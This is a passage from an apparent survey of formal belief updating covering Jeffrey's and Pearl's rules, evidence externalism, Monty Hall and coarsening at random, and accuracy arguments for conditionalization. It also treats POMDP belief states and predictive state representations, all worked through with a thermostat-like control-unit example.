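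The glance at the cloth gives likelihoods in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3 for green, blue and violet. Multiplying them by the priors 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 and rescaling gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, as in Jeffrey's example. The same ratio applies to other agents. If the shopkeeper starts with 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the glance should lead to about 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, leaving blue only slightly more probable than green.

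The choice of rule can greatly affect the new credence. Suppose that in midsummer, when the credence in cold is 0.1, a technician inspects the room and reports "80 per cent cold". If the report describes what to believe now, taking everything into account, Jeffrey's rule applies and the new credence is 0.8. If it describes the strength of the technician's evidence, Pearl's rule applies, the odds go up by a factor of 4, and the new credence is about 0.31. The wording allows either reading, and *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) treats interpreting such informal statements as a separate problem from choosing an updating method. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) describes Jeffrey's rule as suited to correcting existing beliefs and Pearl's as suited to improving them, and adds that only Pearl's updates can be applied in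 any order with the same result.

This ambiguity arises when scientists report measurement errors. Munk and colleagues give the example of a ball whose fall lasts 0.5 seconds, give or take 0.05. This may mean that the true time has a distribution centred on 0.5, or that a clock with errors of about 0.05 displayed exactly 0.5. The first reading calls for Jeffrey's rule and the second for virtual evidence, and the two can give very different estimates of the strength of gravity. Munk and colleagues also point out that virtual evidence always fits into the agent's original model, because it only adds a variable, whereas Jeffrey's new credences may not fit, because there may be no possible evidence that would have led from the original model to those credences.

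Good's theorem that free information does no harm also holds for virtual evidence. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* proves this for an agent that has credences about which piece of virtual evidence it will receive, if the possible pieces form a partition. Graves had already extended the theorem to Jeffrey's rule, but the newer proof assumes less about the agent.

Garber's difficulty remains, because multiplying the likelihoods for two glances is correct only if the glances are independent once the colour is known, and glances by the light of the same candle are not. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) also traces the difference between Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules to whether they treat several pieces of evidence as independent. To decide whether a second glance is independent of the first, an agent needs a model of how candlelight affects what it sees.

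I obtained the ratio 56 : 20 : 3 by dividing the credences after the glance by those before, so it can't explain why the later credences were right. An agent that started from the likelihoods would need to know how probable such an appearance is if the cloth is green, blue or violet. That is a sensor model, like the control unit's 0.8 and 0.2. But an agent with a sensor model already has credences about its percepts, and could conditionalize on the percept.

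### Does experience support anything by itself?

In 1992, David Christensen raised a more general worry based on confirmational holism, the view that what an experience supports depends on the agent's background beliefs. Weisberg turned it into a second argument against Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.30 that the cloth is green and 0.10 that the room has a green bulb, and treats the two as independent. It glances at the cloth, applies the rule to the alternatives "green" and "not green", and raises its credence in "green" to 0.70. Then it learns that the bulb is green. Its credence that the cloth is green should drop, because a green bulb would make almost any cloth look green. But rigidity has kept its credence in a green bulb at 0.10 conditional on either alternative, so the cloth's colour and the bulb's are still independent, and learning about the bulb leaves its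 credence in a green cloth at 0.70.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg has applied the rule to alternatives for which rigidity fails. A small sensor model bears him out. Suppose that the cloth is certain to look green if it is green or if the bulb is, and otherwise looks green with probability 0.1. Four combinations of cloth and bulb are possible:

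| Cloth and bulb | Credence before | Probability of a green look | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cloth, white bulb | 0.27 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Green cloth, green bulb | 0.03 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Other cloth, white bulb | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Other cloth, green bulb | 0.07 | 1 | 0.16 |

The credence in a green cloth rises from 0.30 to about 0.69. If the agent then learns that the bulb is green, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the credence returns to 0.30, as it should. Rigidity failed for "not green" in the first update. Given that the cloth is some other colour, the credence in a green bulb rose from 0.10 to about 0.53, because a green bulb is then the most likely reason the cloth looks green.

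Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that such cases threaten Jeffrey's rule. Gallow accepts more of Weisberg's argument. He thinks that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule covers theory-dependent evidence, meaning evidence where what the agent learns depends on which theory is true. His own rule does, and it reduces to conditionalization when the evidence does not depend on theory.

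Wagner's reply saves Jeffrey's rule from contradiction. As Schwarz makes clear, however, the alternatives for a glance by candlelight must then cover the lighting, the condition of the agent's eyes and whether the agent is dreaming. The rule was originally attractive because nobody could state a proposition detailed enough to capture a glance, but it needs alternatives that are about as hard to state. The last column of the table also came from the probability of a green look, so the example works by conditionalizing on an appearance.

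In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz restores certainty without Lewis's given. He adds an "imaginary" dimension to the possibilities over which an agent has credences. Each type of sensory input makes the agent certain of a proposition in that dimension, and the agent's prior connects these propositions to ordinary ones about cloth and candles. The imaginary propositions serve as labels that let the agent tell inputs apart and remember which ones it has had, and they need not describe inner experiences or nerve firings. The control unit's "cold" is such a label. The unit needs no theory of what a reading is, as long as it can tell "cold" from "warm" and has likelihoods for both.

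### Inputs without probabilities

Theories that represent belief without probabilities need inputs too. In the AGM framework, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, an agent's beliefs form a set of sentences, and an "epistemic input" is a sentence that the agent must come to accept. The framework constrains which old beliefs the agent may give up to make room for it, but does not specify how experience produced the sentence. In *A Belief Revision Framework for Revising Epistemic States with Partial Epistemic States*, Ma, Liu and Benferhat also allow inputs that order possible situations by plausibility. In Spohn's ranking theory, which grades disbelief in whole numbers, an input is a proposition together with a degree of firmness. This number can describe either the agent's final state or the change that the evidence makes. For a unit that keeps a tally of its readings,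 this is the difference between "set the tally to 2" and "add 2". Jeffrey's inputs and Field's differ in a parallel way. Weisberg has argued that undermining evidence, such as the discovery of a green bulb, is a problem for ranking theory as well, and Huber denies this too.

### Is evidence inside the agent?

Lewis, Schlick and Schwarz all look for an input that the agent can be sure it has received. Internalists about evidence defend a related idea, that an agent's evidence depends only on its experiences and other mental states as they are from the inside. Suppose a cloth looks equally green to two people, one in daylight and the other under a hidden green bulb. Neither can tell which situation they are in, and it seems unfair to call the second less reasonable for believing that the cloth is green. Internalists explain this by saying that both people have the same evidence.

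Timothy Williamson rejects the explanation. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he holds that an agent's evidence is exactly what the agent knows. If the person in daylight knows that the cloth is green, that proposition is part of their evidence. The person under the bulb does not know it, because it is false, and may know only that the cloth looks green. The two then have different evidence, even though everything seems the same to both. Conditionalization, as usually stated, allows the learned proposition to be false, but on Williamson's view it must be true, because nobody can know something false.

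He also argues that retreating to appearances would not give internalists the guarantee they want. Suppose someone feels freezing cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she can't notice any change from one moment to the next. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a moment later, when things seem almost the same to her, or her belief would be too unreliable to count as knowledge. If she always knew when she felt cold, then feeling cold at one moment would imply feeling cold at the next, and repeating this step would prove that she feels cold at noon, when she is hot. So there must be moments when she feels cold without knowing it. A critic can question whether knowledge needs so wide a margin for error. But if the argument works, even Lewis's given can be present without the agent being able to tell.

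Williamson's account doesn't fit Savage's definition of an observation. Suppose a cloth looks green, and the agent has credence 0.9 that it is green in ordinary light and 0.1 that it is white under a green bulb. In ordinary light the agent comes to know that the cloth is green, and its credence becomes 1. Under the bulb it learns nothing new, and its credence stays at 0.9. Its expected credence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The agent can therefore foresee that its credence may rise but cannot fall. Savage's observations never have this effect, because they divide the states into cells that do not overlap. For example, the control unit's expected credence in cold is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as its initial credence.

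One repair is to conditionalize on having received the evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. The person under the bulb could then rule out ordinary light, because they would have received different evidence in ordinary light. But someone under a hidden bulb can reason this way only if they already know which evidence they have. The formal models of agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent always registers which percept it has received.

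## Why does it matter how an input was produced?

Suppose the control unit's sensor now runs on a battery. The readings it transmits are always correct, but it fails to transmit half of the time in a cold room and a tenth of the time in a warm one. With a prior of 0.5 for each state, the probability of silence is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so after a silence the unit's credence in cold should be 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. A unit that conditions only on the content of its inputs would stay at 0.5, because a silence has no content.

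To avoid this mistake, the unit has to condition on having received a given input (here, none), which can be stronger evidence than the input's content. This also holds when the input is a true statement.

### Monty Hall

The standard example is the Monty Hall puzzle. Selvin posed it, and according to *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), Marilyn vos Savant popularized it years later in her magazine column. A game show contestant faces three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats, and the car is equally likely to be behind any of them. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other doors and reveal a goat. He opens door 3 and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2.

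Conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 3" ignores how the host chose which door to open. It gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, so there seems to be no reason to switch. The host has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but he has a choice if it is behind door 1. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1.

| Car behind | Prior | Probability that the host opens door 3 | Product |
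|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | q | q/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Bayes' rule gives:

P(door 1 | host opens door 3) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

If the host chooses at random, q is 1/2 and the posterior for door 1 is 1/3, so switching wins two times out of three. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and the posterior is 1/2. If he opens door 3 only when he has to, q is 0 and the car is certainly behind door 2. Conditioning only on "not behind door 3" gives 1/2 in all three cases. A contestant who doesn't know q can use its expected value, which is 1/2 if she has no reason to think the host prefers either door.

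Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is and tosses a coin to decide between doors 2 and 3. He opens door 3 and happens to reveal a goat, and the contestant sees exactly what she would have seen with a host who knew where the car was. The probability of this outcome is 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the posterior for door 1 is 1/2 and switching doesn't help.

### Protocols and larger spaces

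In 1985 the statistician Glenn Shafer argued that conditioning needs a protocol, a set of rules that determines in advance what information the agent may receive at each stage. Without one, the agent can't tell how likely it was to receive that information in each possible state of the world. The usual version of Monty Hall gives part of a protocol but leaves out how the host chooses when he could open either of two doors. Shafer (2022) quotes Gong and Meng's diagnosis of such puzzles, which is that the story implies a joint distribution but specifies only part of it.

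Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, turn this idea into a comparison between two spaces. The naive space contains only the possible worlds, which in Monty Hall are the three locations of the car. The sophisticated space contains runs, each of which combines a world with the observations that the agent makes in it. Monty Hall has four runs:

| Car behind | Host opens | Probability |
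|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | q/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

When the host opens door 3, conditioning in the sophisticated space eliminates the top and bottom rows, but conditioning in the naive space eliminates only the worlds in which the car is behind door 3. The probability of door 1 therefore still includes that of the top row, in which the host would have opened a different door. Savage had already used a larger space of this kind for the noisy sensor when he added "sensor right" and "sensor wrong" to the description of each state.

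The distinction doesn't depend on how we interpret probability. As Grünwald and Halpern point out, q could be the contestant's credence or a frequency she worked out from weeks of watching the show.

But building the sophisticated space can be hard. In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier is lost in a region made up of Blue and Red territory, each divided into a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each of the four areas a credence of 1/4. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and then the radio fails. Under one popular rule, she adopts the credences that satisfy this constraint and are closest to her old ones, measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence in Blue from 0.5 to about 0.53, although the message seems to have no bearing on whether she is in Blue or Red. Any odds other than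 even would also have raised it. Grove and Halpern constructed a sophisticated space in which her credence in Blue stays at 0.5, but they had to specify what else headquarters might have said and under what conditions. Judy could hardly have done that before she heard the message.

### When is the shortcut safe?

Statisticians call the condition under which naive conditioning works "coarsening at random". A report such as "not behind door 3" is a coarse description of the world because it fits more than one. The condition requires that the probability of receiving a report U is the same in every world that fits it:

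P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′), for all worlds w and w′ in U with positive probability

Suppose the contestant in Monty Hall picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. Naive conditioning, which only rules out the opened door, gives each remaining door a probability of 1/2. When the host opens door 3, this is correct only if q is 1. But if q is 1, he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the contestant should then be certain where the car is. No value of q makes naive conditioning correct for both doors the host might open.

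Grünwald and Halpern show that this happens whenever an agent may receive either of two true reports that overlap, unless the worlds that fit both have a total probability of 0 or 1. A world that fits only report A always produces A. If there is such a world, coarsening at random requires every world that fits A to do the same, including those that also fit B. The worlds that fit both then never produce B, so B fails the condition if worlds that fit only B produce it.

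*Robust Probability Updating* gives a similar example with a fair die. Someone rolls it and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a coin to choose if both are true. After the first report, naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 but 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a roll of 3 or 4 produces the other report half the time.

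Naive conditioning is safe for every possible distribution only if the reports never overlap, as with the cells in Savage's definition of an observation. When reports overlap, it can still be safe in special cases, such as that of the forgetful host. He chooses between two tests, "is the car behind door 2?" and "is the car behind door 3?", without regard to where the car is, and then shows the contestant the result. Grünwald and Halpern describe the general process as choosing a sensor independently of the world and then reading it. The knowing host violates this independence because he looks at the answers before choosing which test to show.

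An agent can't check the condition from its reports alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, when there are finitely many possible reports, every distribution of reports is consistent with coarsening at random. Suppose the room is cold on half of all days. The unit with the battery-powered sensor then receives "cold" on 25 per cent of days, "warm" on 45 per cent and nothing on 30 per cent. A model in which failures are independent of temperature matches these figures exactly if the sensor fails on 30 per cent of days and the room is cold on about 36 per cent. The two models predict the same reports, but after a silence the first gives a credence of 0.83 that the room is cold, and the second gives 0.36.

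Medical researchers have this problem when patients drop out of a drug trial. They can apply the results to everyone only if the drug affects those who leave the same way it affects those who stay. Grünwald and Halpern mention a study in which physicians judged that the effects on the two groups were very different.

Jeffrey's rule requires an even stricter condition. If a glance at a cloth leads to credences of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in green, blue and violet, all the worlds in which the cloth is green must be equally likely to produce that glance, and the same must hold for blue and violet. The hidden green bulb violated this condition because a cloth of another colour was more likely to look green under it than under a white bulb.

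### The accuracy argument for conditionalization

So far the agent has known which input it received, and the only question has been what to condition on. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue that an agent should update by conditioning because it should expect this to lead to the most accurate credences.

Their argument depends on a measure of accuracy. A simple one scores a credence c that the room is cold as 1 − (1 − c)² if it is cold and 1 − c² if it is warm, so certainty scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong. This measure is strictly proper, which means that an agent expects its own credence to score higher than any other.

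With the original sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time, the control unit can compare plans before it takes a reading. Keeping its credence at 0.5 has an expected score of 0.75. Becoming certain of whatever the sensor reads has an expected score of 0.80, since it scores 1 when the sensor is right and 0 when it is wrong. Conditionalizing, which gives a credence of 0.8 after "cold" and 0.2 after "warm", has an expected score of 0.84. No plan does better, because under a strictly proper score the conditional credence is the best choice for each reading, and a plan's expected score is an average over the readings. This proof has the same form as the proof of Good's theorem.

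The argument assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. It also assumes that the agent learns only truths. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that Greaves and Wallace state only the partition assumption but need both. Together, the two assumptions are equivalent to assuming that the agent is certain it will learn a proposition if and only if that proposition is true.

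Schoenfield's counterexample is a person who is about to turn on the radio. She may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but even if it is raining there, she might hear only static and not learn it. Schoenfield argues that the same problem can arise if we instead say the listener learns that the radio is reporting rain, or that she is having an experience of hearing such a report. The radio may be reporting rain when she hears static, and her experience may include a British accent and a pause before "Singapore" that she doesn't notice. Small children also seem to learn about the world without having the concepts to describe their own experience.

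Without the two assumptions, the most accurate plan is to condition on L(P) after learning P, rather than on P itself. L(P) is the proposition that P is the strongest thing the agent learns directly, before any inference. Even if the propositions that the agent might learn overlap, the L(P) propositions form a partition, because the agent learns exactly one strongest proposition. (If it learns nothing, Schoenfield counts this as learning a trivial truth.) Greaves and Wallace's mathematics therefore applies to the L(P) propositions.

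Suppose that the listener has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and that if it is raining she will hear a report of it with probability 0.4. In all other cases she will hear static. When she hears static, she has learned nothing about the weather, so if she conditions only on what she has learned about it, she stays at 0.5. If she also conditions on the fact that she learned nothing, her credence falls to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. This plan has an expected accuracy of about 0.81, compared with 0.80 for staying at 0.5 after static. Grünwald and Halpern would also advise her to condition on having learned nothing.

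### What if the agent can't tell what it has learned?

Schoenfield's result implies that if the rational way to update is the one with the highest expected accuracy, then an agent that learns P must be certain that it has learned P. Externalists about evidence such as Williamson deny this. Schoenfield also shows that even if facts other than what the agent has learned determine which credences are rational, the accuracy-maximising agent will be certain of those facts exactly when they obtain. For example, if an experience directly shifts an agent's credences, as Jeffrey thought, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to condition on the proposition that the shift has occurred.

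The cloth example shows how demanding this is. The cloth is either green in ordinary light (credence 0.9) or white under a hidden green bulb (0.1). Williamson's agent conditionalizes and ends up with a credence in green of 1 in ordinary light and 0.9 under the bulb, for an expected accuracy of about 0.92. Schoenfield's plan leads to credences of 1 and 0, for an expected accuracy of 1, but it requires someone under the bulb to be certain that the cloth is white.

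Aaron Bronfman had already objected to a similar rule, arguing that we should compare only plans the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that it is unclear whose view of the agent's abilities should count. Suppose a parent rationally but wrongly believes that she can't help being certain that her child is the best player on the team. If her own view counts, she ought to be certain of this even when the evidence shows that the child is mediocre. Schoenfield also notes that Greaves and Wallace are describing an ideal processor of information, for whom adding "I learned that" to a proposition is no harder than deducing the proposition's consequences.

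This reply works for the radio, since the listener can tell static from a report. It doesn't work for the bulb if the agent is an input-output system that receives the percept "looks green" in both situations, because no policy can give different responses to the same history. The best credence for "looks green" is then 0.9 in both situations, with an expected accuracy of 0.91. For the same reason, the agent can't use ordinary conditionalization on what it knows.

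### Plans that go wrong

Gallow (2021), in *Updating for externalists*, accepts that an agent can rationally be uncertain about its own evidence, and looks for a rule that such an agent could follow. He rejects conditionalization partly because of a result by Bernhard Salow. According to Gallow, the result shows that an externalist who conditionalizes could design experiments guaranteed to raise a chosen credence. Looking at the cloth is close to such an experiment, because it can raise the credence in green but not lower it. Gallow's own theory uses accuracy to evaluate the agent's dispositions to respond to evidence, and allows that these dispositions may not work perfectly.

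*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) also starts from imperfect responses. Someone who plans to be certain of every truth will probably end up certain of some falsehoods, so a plan's accuracy depends on how reliably the agent can carry it out. If an agent's beliefs track certain facts perfectly, those facts serve as evidence, and the usual accuracy argument supports planning to conditionalize on them. In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz explains that the standard picture assumes this perfect sensitivity throughout, and that real agents don't have it.

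To see the effect of such mistakes in the cloth example, suppose the agent plans one credence for ordinary light and another for the bulb. In ordinary light it always follows the right part of the plan, but under the bulb it mistakenly follows the ordinary-light part half of the time. It therefore follows the ordinary-light part with probability 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the probability that it does so and the cloth is green is 0.90. The most accurate credence to plan for ordinary light is then 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. This credence would be 1 if the agent always noticed the bulb, as on Schoenfield's plan, and 0.9 if it never did, as for the agent with one percept.

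In *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, Schwarz points out that Gallow, like Isaacs and Russell, assumes that whenever an agent's evidence doesn't settle what its evidence is, the agent has evidence that it responds irrationally. He finds this assumption puzzling at first but thinks it makes sense. An externalist who rejects it might hope to keep both conditionalization and the accuracy standard. In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis agrees that the usual argument against combining the two relies on premises that externalists reject, but argues that externalists have to give up one of the two anyway. According to the betting argument for conditionalization, an agent that plans to update in any other way can accept a series of bets that may lose money and can't make any. A speaker at Oxford's Jowett Society (2018) argued that this argument conflicts with externalism too, so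 externalists can't simply turn to it instead.

### Putting the source into the model

In practice, a modeller has to include in the model of the world both the sensor and whatever determines which of its readings reach the agent. Suppose the control unit has two of the original sensors, whose errors are independent, and a relay that sends it a single reading. To protect the pipes, an engineer has set the relay to send "cold" if either sensor reads "cold". The unit now receives "cold" with probability 0.96 in a cold room and 0.36 in a warm one. With an even prior, "cold" should raise its credence in cold to about 0.73, and "warm" should lower it to about 0.06. A unit whose model included each sensor's accuracy but not the relay's rule would set that credence to 0.8 and 0.2 instead.

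If the modeller doesn't know how the relay works, the unit can have credences about that too, just as the contestant can about q. This makes the world larger, and something may in turn determine how the engineer sets relays. Gong and Meng describe every precise model as part of a larger one that the modeller doesn't know enough to specify. The precise model is then close to what Savage called a small world.

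The relay and the game-show host are outside the agent, so a dualistic model can include them in the environment. But the mistakes that Isaacs and Russell discuss happen in the agent's own processing. To allow for these mistakes, the agent needs hypotheses about how it forms its beliefs, which a dualistic model doesn't have.

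## How does a stream of inputs become a belief about a hidden world?

So far, the control unit has mostly dealt with a room that didn't change. Real rooms cool and warm between readings, partly because of the heater, so the unit has to keep its estimate up to date. The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) gave an early treatment, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected this kind of work to artificial intelligence.

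A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of percepts;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a sensor model O(e | s′, a), the probability of percept e once the world has reached s′;
- a reward for each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives a percept instead of the state. The agent knows every part of the model and is uncertain only about which state the world is in.

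### Prediction and correction

The agent's belief state b gives each state s a credence b(s). After an action and a percept, the agent updates it in two steps. It first works out where the world has probably moved, before taking the percept into account:

b̂(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

It then applies Bayes' rule, with the predicted credences b̂ as its prior:

b′(s′) = O(e | s′, a) × b̂(s′) / P(e | b, a)

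Suppose a first "cold" reading has raised the unit's credence in cold from 0.5 to 0.8. With the heater off, a cold room stays cold until the next reading with probability 0.9, and a warm room turns cold with probability 0.3. The predicted credence in cold is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the next reading is "warm", the weights are 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156 for cold and 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.176 for warm, so the new credence in cold is 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.176), or about 0.47. If the room could not change, the two readings would have cancelled out and returned the credence to 0.5.

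The action affects the result through the prediction step. Suppose that with the heater on, a cold room stays cold with probability 0.5 and a warm one turns cold with probability 0.1. The predicted credence that the room is cold is then 0.42, and the same "warm" reading lowers it to about 0.15.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent starts with a credence of 1/3 in each of those three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west, and a wall stops it at either end. If it doesn't see the goal, its credences in squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a good idea of where it is, even though both percepts were the same, because from square 2 it would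 probably have reached the goal.

### Why can the belief state replace the history?

A history gets longer with every cycle, while a belief state over two room temperatures is always a single number. If the model is correct, replacing the history with the belief state loses no information about future percepts. By the Markov property, the past affects future percepts only through the current state. For any plan of future actions, the probability of a sequence of percepts is therefore the average of its probabilities from each state s, weighted by b(s). Updating the belief state requires only the old belief state, the latest action and the latest percept. So two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same predictions from then on, whatever the agent does. In statistical terms, the belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history.

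An agent can therefore choose its actions from its belief state alone without losing any expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which computes the belief state b, and a policy, which maps b to an action. The control unit is divided in the same way, into its stored estimate and its switch.

No simpler summary can replace the full distribution in every case. With the payoffs from the frost detector example (10 for heating a cold room, −90 for heating a warm one), the unit should heat only if its credence in cold is above 0.9. After one "cold" reading its credence is 0.8, so it should leave the heater off. After a second, again with the heater off in between, its credence is about 0.93, so it should heat. Cold is the most probable state in both cases, so a unit that kept only the most probable state couldn't distinguish them. A single best guess with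 a margin of error can also fail. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Averaging the two would put it on a floor where it almost certainly isn't.

Since belief states change by known probabilities, the agent can treat its belief state as the state of a new decision problem, and it observes this state perfectly. The reward for a belief state is the average reward over the states, weighted by b. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that if the model is correct, b matches the true probabilities, so the agent's expected reward is also correct. But a unit with the wrong sensor model can have a high credence that the room is warm, and therefore a high expected reward, when the room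 is cold enough to freeze the pipes.

The Markov property also constrains how the modeller defines the states. If the unit does not know whether its sensor is wired to be always right or always wrong, a belief state over "cold" and "warm" alone is not enough, because earlier readings affect how the unit should interpret the next one. The modeller has to add the wiring to the state, which makes four hidden states instead of two.

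### What can the inputs not settle?

Suppose we swap the names of the hidden states in the room's model but keep the names of the readings. Everything in the model that applied to cold rooms now applies to warm ones, and vice versa.

| | Original model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence in cold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "cold" in a cold room | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "cold" in a warm room | 0.2 | 0.8 |
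| Cold room stays cold, heater off | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Warm room turns cold, heater off | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Credence in cold after "cold" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the next reading is "warm" | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Credence in cold after "cold", "warm" | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The swapped model describes a sensor that is usually wrong, in a room that tends to stay warm. It gives every sequence of readings the same probability as the original model does, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. If a unit starts with credence 0.5 in each model, those credences and its overall credence that the room is cold will all stay at 0.5, however many readings arrive.

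An engineer's comparison of the sensor with a thermometer may tell us which model is right, but the unit can use that comparison only if it is in the unit's prior or arrives as a percept. If we give the unit the thermometer's display as a second percept, we can again exchange the hidden states' names, this time for both instruments at once, and the two models still make the same predictions.

A better objection is that these are the same model under two sets of names. If we also swap the rewards, this is correct as far as the unit's behaviour goes, because both versions lead to the same setting after every history. But "cold" in the unit's belief then means only "the state that usually produces 'cold' readings", and the designer connects that state with low temperature. If the rewards instead stay attached to the names and never appear among the percepts, the two models lead to opposite settings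 after a "cold" reading, and a unit with the wrong model can never detect the error from its percepts.

The number of hidden states can also change without affecting the percepts. If we add a lamp that is sealed in a box and affects no reading, the number of states doubles, but the unit's credence that the lamp is on stays at its prior value.

### Predictions without hidden states

*Predictive Representations of State*, by Littman, Sutton and Singh, leaves out hidden states and instead represents the agent's situation by predictions about future percepts. A test is a sequence of actions and percepts, such as "heater off, 'cold'". Its prediction is the probability of getting those percepts, in order, if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation, or PSR, is a set of tests whose predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

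For the room with the heater off, one test is enough. Let p be the probability that the next reading is "cold". If the credence in cold is b, then p = 0.38 + 0.36b, so after the first "cold" reading p is 0.668. The unit can update p directly:

after "cold": p′ = (0.86p − 0.096) / p

after "warm": p′ = (0.356 − 0.26p) / (1 − p)

In each formula, the numerator is the probability of getting this reading and then "cold", and the denominator is the probability of getting this reading. A "warm" reading lowers p from 0.668 to about 0.55, the same value the POMDP predicts from its credence of 0.47. The original model and the swapped one lead to the same two formulas, so a unit that uses them doesn't have to choose between the models.

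Littman and colleagues proved that if a POMDP with n states can model an environment, so can a PSR with at most n tests, using predictions that combine linearly. Their example is a row of five states with two actions. "Float" moves the system one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The percept is 1 if the agent chooses "reset" when the system is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, the probability that another reset would give 1 is 1. As the agent keeps floating, this probability goes to 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on down towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent percepts is enough to predict it, because a long run of floats looks the same however long it has lasted. A POMDP tracks five credences, and a linear PSR uses five tests. With a nonlinear update, two tests are enough, because two successive numbers in the sequence show how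 many times the agent has floated since the reset.

Singh, James and Rudary, in *Predictive State Representations*, start from an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test. Each entry is the probability of seeing the test's percepts if the agent takes the test's actions after that history. They treat this table as the system itself and call the hidden states of a POMDP "nominal". The smallest linear PSR has as many tests as the table's rank, which is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. Some systems have finite rank but cannot be represented by any POMDP with finitely many states, and Herbert Jaeger built one with rank 3. PSRs can represent it because their update formulas may contain negative numbers, like the −0.26 above, whereas the numbers in a POMDP's update are probabilities. So hidden states are an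 additional assumption about the world, and a fairly strong one if there must be finitely many.

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, similarly groups histories into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the model built from these states is the unique smallest model that predicts as well as possible. Their processes have no inputs. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes the ε-transducer, the corresponding model for processes with inputs, and Baltieri and colleagues apply it to environments. In this model, two histories are equivalent if they give every test the same probability, including tests whose actions the agent would never take. Baltieri and colleagues treat a causal state as an idealised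 PSR that uses all tests.

The smallest predictive model of a process can still have infinitely many states. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), a process may have finitely many causal states, a fractal set of them or a continuum. The room has infinitely many, although two hidden states are enough to generate all its readings. The hold-and-reset environment of Baltieri and colleagues also has infinitely many. Despite their name, causal states are guaranteed to show what would happen under different conditions only if the system is fully observed, according to *Causal blankets* (2020). Otherwise they are just the best available predictors.

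Whether an agent can do without hidden states depends on what it wants. If its goals concern only future percepts, including rewards, it needs only a set of predictions. Savage's decision maker cares about consequences, which may include a frozen pipe behind a wall. A PSR can include the test "open the wall and see whether the pipe has burst" if the agent can open walls and burst pipes look different from sound ones. But it cannot express concern for a pipe that no possible test would reveal.

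### Solomonoff induction

Someone must supply the parameters of a POMDP or PSR, or a way to learn them. Hidden states make learning hard because they start out interchangeable, and Littman and colleagues say this symmetry is why learning algorithms so often get stuck on poor solutions. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed starting instead with every hypothesis a computer could express.

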